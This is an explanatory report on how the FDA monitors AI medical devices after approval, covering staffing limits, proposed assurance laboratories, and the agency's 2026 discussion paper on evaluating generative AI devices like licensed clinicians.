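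The FDA has more leverage over devices with a PCCP. Under section 515C, it can require the plan to include performance standards for the changes and notification if the device stops working as intended. But companies choose whether to submit a plan, and the FDA can't use this power over those that don't.

Some people think the FDA needs no new powers because the existing rules are already flexible. Some of them worry more about the cost of extra monitoring.

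### Cost and barriers to entry

CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the health care lawyer Douglas Grimm and the investor Douglas McCormack, argues that continuing oversight favors large companies. It cites estimates that a digital health startup should budget $75,000 to $250,000 for basic regulatory and security costs, and more than $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance. Monitoring would add to these costs for as long as the product stayed in use. Large companies can spread the cost over many customers, and hospitals may prefer them because they seem more likely to stay in good standing with regulators.

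Small hospitals could also fall further behind in using AI if each hospital had to run its own checks. In 2024, 86 percent of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37 percent of independent ones.

These are good reasons to share the work and focus on riskier devices, but they don't show that monitoring is unnecessary. The startup estimates cover the cost of reaching the market and don't list monitoring separately. Buying from a big company also doesn't remove the need to check the product. In a study the article cites, publicly traded companies made just over half of AI devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of recall events. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices.

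### What the FDA has done since 2025

Since Future Pulse published a forecast of closer monitoring under Trump, the FDA has taken several steps in that direction, but none requires AI device makers in general to track their products' accuracy.

On September 30, 2025, the agency asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect and correct changes. It was especially interested in methods that hospitals and clinics already use on a large scale. Comments closed on December 1, and CPI reports that respondents disagreed about how much monitoring there should be and how to do it.

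The FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 that covers the whole life of an AI device. Michelle Tarver, the head of its device center, said in April 2026 that the draft covers monitoring after deployment because models can drift and affect patients, MedTech Dive reported. The final version was a second-tier priority on the FDA's agenda for fiscal 2026. On October 1, 2026, the agency moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, along with draft guidance on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Such guidance generally consists of recommendations, so the final version would not by itself give the FDA the power to demand performance data.

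Generative AI makes monitoring harder because the same question can produce different answers. An FDA advisory committee spent much of November 21, 2024 on the problem, according to the meeting transcript, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Members discussed a central registry to track safety and accuracy, but thought it would be difficult to set up across all health systems. The FDA returned to the subject in its August 2026 discussion paper, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It also warns that poorly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

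The FDA has hired ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, to develop a surveillance system for AI devices (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). This is the newest and most concrete step so far. Regulators currently have no central way to track how AI devices perform after deployment. The system will need data from hospitals and manufacturers, but the contract does not give the FDA any new power to require them to provide it.

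## The FDA's limited capacity and who else could check medical AI

During his last year as FDA commissioner, Robert Califf told audiences that the agency could not check medical AI by itself. In December 2024, Reader and colleagues wrote in Future Pulse that Califf had repeatedly said he lacked the staff and authority to review all of it.

His best-known remark came at a conference in January 2024, when he said, "We'd need another doubling of size," and added that taxpayers didn't seem very interested in paying for that. Reader quoted him in her February article and noted that he had since made the same point at a meeting of FDA stakeholders.

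He gave a fuller argument in *Remarks by FDA Commissioner Robert M. Califf* (2024), a March 5 speech to the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private-sector group whose members include technology companies, hospitals and universities. He said the issue was "too large to be contained within the FDA". Someone has to keep testing an algorithm because its accuracy will drift. Someone also has to follow up the patients it assessed, or a valid sample of them, to find out whether it was right. Califf said no U.S. health system could do this systematically once patients left the hospital, because there is no national way to track them. He had also heard that hospitals were choosing AI by its effect on their finances, whereas the FDA judges a product by its effect on health.

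In October 2024, Califf and two FDA colleagues, Haider Warraich and Troy Tazbaz, warned in *JAMA* that the effort needed to evaluate AI models repeatedly "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme", MedTech Dive reported. They wanted industry to do more of the work, but wrote that neither developers nor clinicians were fully equipped to keep testing AI where doctors use it.

He was blunter that fall in an interview at a cardiology meeting, which HealthExec published as *FDA commissioner urges health systems to strengthen AI quality oversight* (2024). He said there was "not a single health system in the U.S." that could continuously validate its AI, and that some bad algorithms were probably already in use.

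Califf was probably right about most hospitals. A majority in the hospital survey tested their AI for accuracy, but one test is much easier than continuous monitoring.

### Staff, legal power and scale

Califf says that the FDA has too few people and too little legal power, and that no central regulator could do the whole job. These claims call for different remedies.

Money could solve the staffing problem. The agency has more AI to handle than before. By March 2024, it had received more than 700 submissions for AI-enabled devices and over 300 for drugs and biological products with AI components. But Califf's "doubling" sounds more like a figure of speech than an estimate, because he gave no calculation and didn't say which products the larger agency would review.

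Even with more staff, the FDA could not review software that the law doesn't treat as a device. The agency told the Government Accountability Office that it wanted to collect performance data and set safeguards for individual algorithms rather than rely on the existing device classes, but as of February 2024 it had not asked Congress for new powers, according to Reader. Some experts thought it was neglecting the powers it had. John Ayers of the University of California San Diego pointed to software from the records company Epic that had failed to detect sepsis, a sometimes fatal reaction to infection. "They should be out there policing this stuff," he said. Epic has since overhauled the algorithm.

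The claim about scale is the hardest to answer with money or legislation. Suppose 1,000 AI devices are each used at 50 hospitals, and each hospital's copy needs one check a year. If a check takes one person a week, those 50,000 checks would occupy about 1,000 people full time. Congress could pay for them, but they would still need patients' diagnoses, which are in the hospitals' records. The FDA therefore needs hospitals' help to monitor devices in use, however large it becomes. It doesn't need that help for premarket review, which it already does centrally, and it can still set the standards that others apply.

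### Remedies in Future Pulse

The September 2024 issue of Future Pulse described several proposals. Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner in Donald Trump's first term, wanted the agency to have wider authority to examine how companies make AI because of the "black box" problem, in which people often can't tell how an algorithm reaches its conclusions. Even then, reviewers can examine how the company built it.

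The FDA tried something related in its Software Precertification pilot, and Califf and his colleagues wrote that such programs might need new legislation. A good process also doesn't guarantee a good product. When the FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition, it noted that experienced companies had submitted inadequate tests.

Gottlieb also suggested that private organizations could certify tools that pose no risk to patients' health. This would leave the FDA more time for dangerous products, but someone would first have to decide which tools were harmless. If companies chose and paid their own certifiers, the certifiers would have a reason to be lenient. *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine*, published by AEI, the think tank where Gottlieb is a fellow, warns instead that the FDA may be too strict, classifying tools as devices because their analysis is sophisticated,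 whatever their intended use.

Mark Sendak of Duke University, who advised the health department's technology office, said that any program for regulating AI must be local because a tool's performance can vary with the setting. "Every health care organization needs to be able to locally govern AI," he told senators in February 2024. Local testing addresses the scale problem because a hospital can test a program on its own scanners and patients, though small hospitals would find this hardest. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published recommendations for using AI. Individual facilities are largely responsible for following them, according to Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026).

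Bakul Patel, who designed much of the FDA's approach to health AI and now works for Google, called for more staff and better postmarket surveillance. Both would help with the devices the FDA already regulates. The obstacle is political. Three months later, Reader and colleagues reported that Congress was prioritizing bills that supported AI innovation over rules that would expand the FDA or create new positions.

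The December issue covered a report by Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank founded by a former Trump adviser. In *Healthcare AI Regulation*, Coleman (2024) complains that policymakers' awareness of AI has at times "substituted for a meaningful understanding of its operation". He wanted the FDA to hire people who understand the technology well enough to see, for example, that a program that records basic health information carries different risks from one that gives medical advice. Hiring specialists is a smaller request than doubling the agency, but it still requires money and AI experts willing to work for the government.

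Coleman proposed a "temporary regulatory sandbox", a small trial under heavy oversight, for AI outside the FDA's framework. Developers could show how their products work, and policymakers could use the results to write better rules. But the trial would need expert supervisors, who are already scarce, and a product that does well under close observation may do worse in ordinary use.

The FDA has since started TEMPO, a pilot with some of the same features. MedTech Dive reports that it lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorization requirements. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Unlike Coleman's sandbox, which was for products outside the FDA's coverage, TEMPO relaxes the rules for products the FDA covers.

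### Assurance laboratories

Califf's preferred remedy was a network of assurance laboratories that would test AI tools, certify them and monitor them in use. Universities and academic health centers would probably run them. Tazbaz and Micky Tripathi, the government's health technology coordinator, joined researchers from Stanford, Johns Hopkins and the Mayo Clinic in a January 2024 *JAMA* article proposing a small number of pilot laboratories. In March, Califf told CHAI that the FDA was considering such a network.

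The idea would bring in expertise that the FDA lacks, and several hospitals could rely on one laboratory's work. But leading medical centers also develop AI or work with technology companies, so a laboratory could be judging its parent institution's product, or a competitor's. Smaller companies and hospitals raised this conflict of interest in 2024, and Reader reported that the involvement of regulators and major universities had not reassured them.

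Rules could reduce the conflict of interest by barring laboratories from testing products in which they or their partners have a stake. Tazbaz and Tripathi acknowledged that a tool tested at a large university may work less well at a small rural hospital, and such rules would not fix that. Ayers preferred that the FDA validate products itself. He also wanted makers to show that their products improve patients' outcomes, whoever does the checking.

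### Staff cuts and new leaders

Califf left office in January 2025, and the agency soon got smaller. In February, the Trump administration fired probationary employees across the government, including some in the FDA's device center, then began asking some of them back about a week later. In late March, the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 more FDA jobs but said it would spare device reviewers and inspectors. The administration was not pursuing the expansion that Califf and Patel had called for, though it is unclear from these totals how many people now review AI or how much the cuts weakened that work.

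The leadership changed too. Marty Makary became commissioner in spring 2025, but by August 2026 Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner. Rick Abramson now leads the Digital Health Center of Excellence, Tazbaz's old unit. Michelle Tarver, who took over the device center in late 2024, still runs it.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

In an August 18, 2026, discussion paper, the FDA considers judging generative AI devices by their competency, an approach inspired "at a high level" by how doctors are evaluated and credentialed.

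Companies usually test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Generative AI accepts almost any question and can answer it in many ways, and the FDA says this range may be too large to sample practically, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Similarly, nobody can test a doctor on every patient they might meet, so examiners test a range of skills and supervisors watch the doctor at work.

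The amount of testing would depend on risk, which the FDA would judge by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, describes some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make that advice less directive.

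The finished product would then take benchmark tests, which are standardized and don't involve patients. The FDA lists ten areas, including recognizing emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and answering consistently when a question is reworded. Excessive caution, such as sending everyone to the hospital, would count against a product.

Next would come clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods:

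- running the software on past patients' information;
- running it alongside real care while hiding its answers from the people providing that care;
- testing it with actors who play patients;
- having clinicians judge its work on real cases;
- conducting a prospective study.

Not every product would need a prospective study.

The FDA has not decided how good a product must be. It suggests comparing products with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. The choice could determine whether a product passes. If the panel handles 95 of 100 cases correctly and the median clinician handles 85, software that handles 90 correctly would meet the median clinician's standard but not the panel's.

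The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this because a premarket study covers only one version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested such a trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She adds that the postmarket ideas may need new legal authority. This is a serious weakness because the FDA has no general power to demand performance data after a product goes on sale.

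Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could maintain test data or carry out parts of the assessment. Such an arrangement would resemble the assurance laboratories and could create the same conflicts of interest.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Patel and David Blumenthal, a Harvard public health professor, had proposed something similar two years earlier. "Regulate them less like devices and more like clinicians," they wrote of generative AI tools, in a passage that Reader and colleagues quoted in September 2024. The two plans have a lot in common, but the FDA's goes less far:

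| | Patel and Blumenthal | FDA discussion paper |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Required training and tests | Benchmarks and clinical confirmation |
| Supervision | Tools work under supervision | Supervised action counts as less risky than autonomous action |
| Later checks | Continuing education as new evidence emerges | Repeated benchmarks and clinician review of sample outputs |
| Permission | A license | Authorization as a medical device |

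Patel and Blumenthal also wanted the tools to report to regulators on the quality of their care, with the performance data made public.

Innolitics says the FDA cites a 2026 article by Patel and Blumenthal, along with work by other researchers. The citation shows that the agency considered their argument, but not that the argument prompted its plan. Others had made similar proposals. In 2025, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argued for licensing and supervising AI, and Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter later endorsed the approach, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*.

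In an editorial on Bressman's article, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the idea "a clever thought experiment". They thought it might make oversight more adaptable, but warned that someone would have to decide who was responsible for the AI and that regulators would need enough expertise. Software has no license or livelihood to lose, as a doctor does, so the penalty for a serious mistake has to fall on a company, a hospital or a supervising clinician.

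Exams may also be a weaker test of software than of people, because public test questions can end up in a model's training data. The FDA recognizes this risk. It also wants graders who are independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model.

States license doctors, while the FDA authorizes products and doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that could do a doctor's job and worry about confusion between regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not address whether the agency already has the necessary authority.

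### Responses in autumn 2026

Commenters who wrote to the FDA by the October deadline disagreed over who should answer for a product's mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is reasonable for design and testing, since a doctor can't inspect a company's model. It works less well for problems that begin inside a hospital, such as those caused by a new scanner, which the developer may not know about.

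The FDA's advisers had disagreed on the same question in November 2024. RAPS reported that some thought manufacturers or health systems should be accountable, and some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". She also wants hospitals to vet the tools, and she welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring.

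Patient advocates are also concerned about products that the paper may not cover. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even when companies don't market them for health. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to keep software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device out of the framework. The FDA can't satisfy both, and it would probably need Congress to change the definition before it could regulate a general-purpose chatbot.

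According to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the device industry group AdvaMed argued in January 2025 that the FDA's existing tools were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update them. After the discussion paper came out, the head of the imaging company Aidoc called specific guidance helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili, who runs UpDoc, whose AI follows up with patients between visits, praised the paper and said that companies could face a patchwork of rules without FDA leadership.

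UpDoc's product shows how unclear the categories still are. Innolitics describes UpDoc's December 2025 clearance as covering a narrow function that uses a large language model, with a fixed protocol underlying the conversation. But the health department told MedTech Dive in late summer 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device.

Lawyers want to know which products the framework would cover and what evidence each would need. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say which functions count as devices or how its risk grid relates to the existing device classes. The firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away. Meanwhile, many companies are building administrative tools that don't need FDA review. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," Suzanne Levy Friedman,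 a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive.
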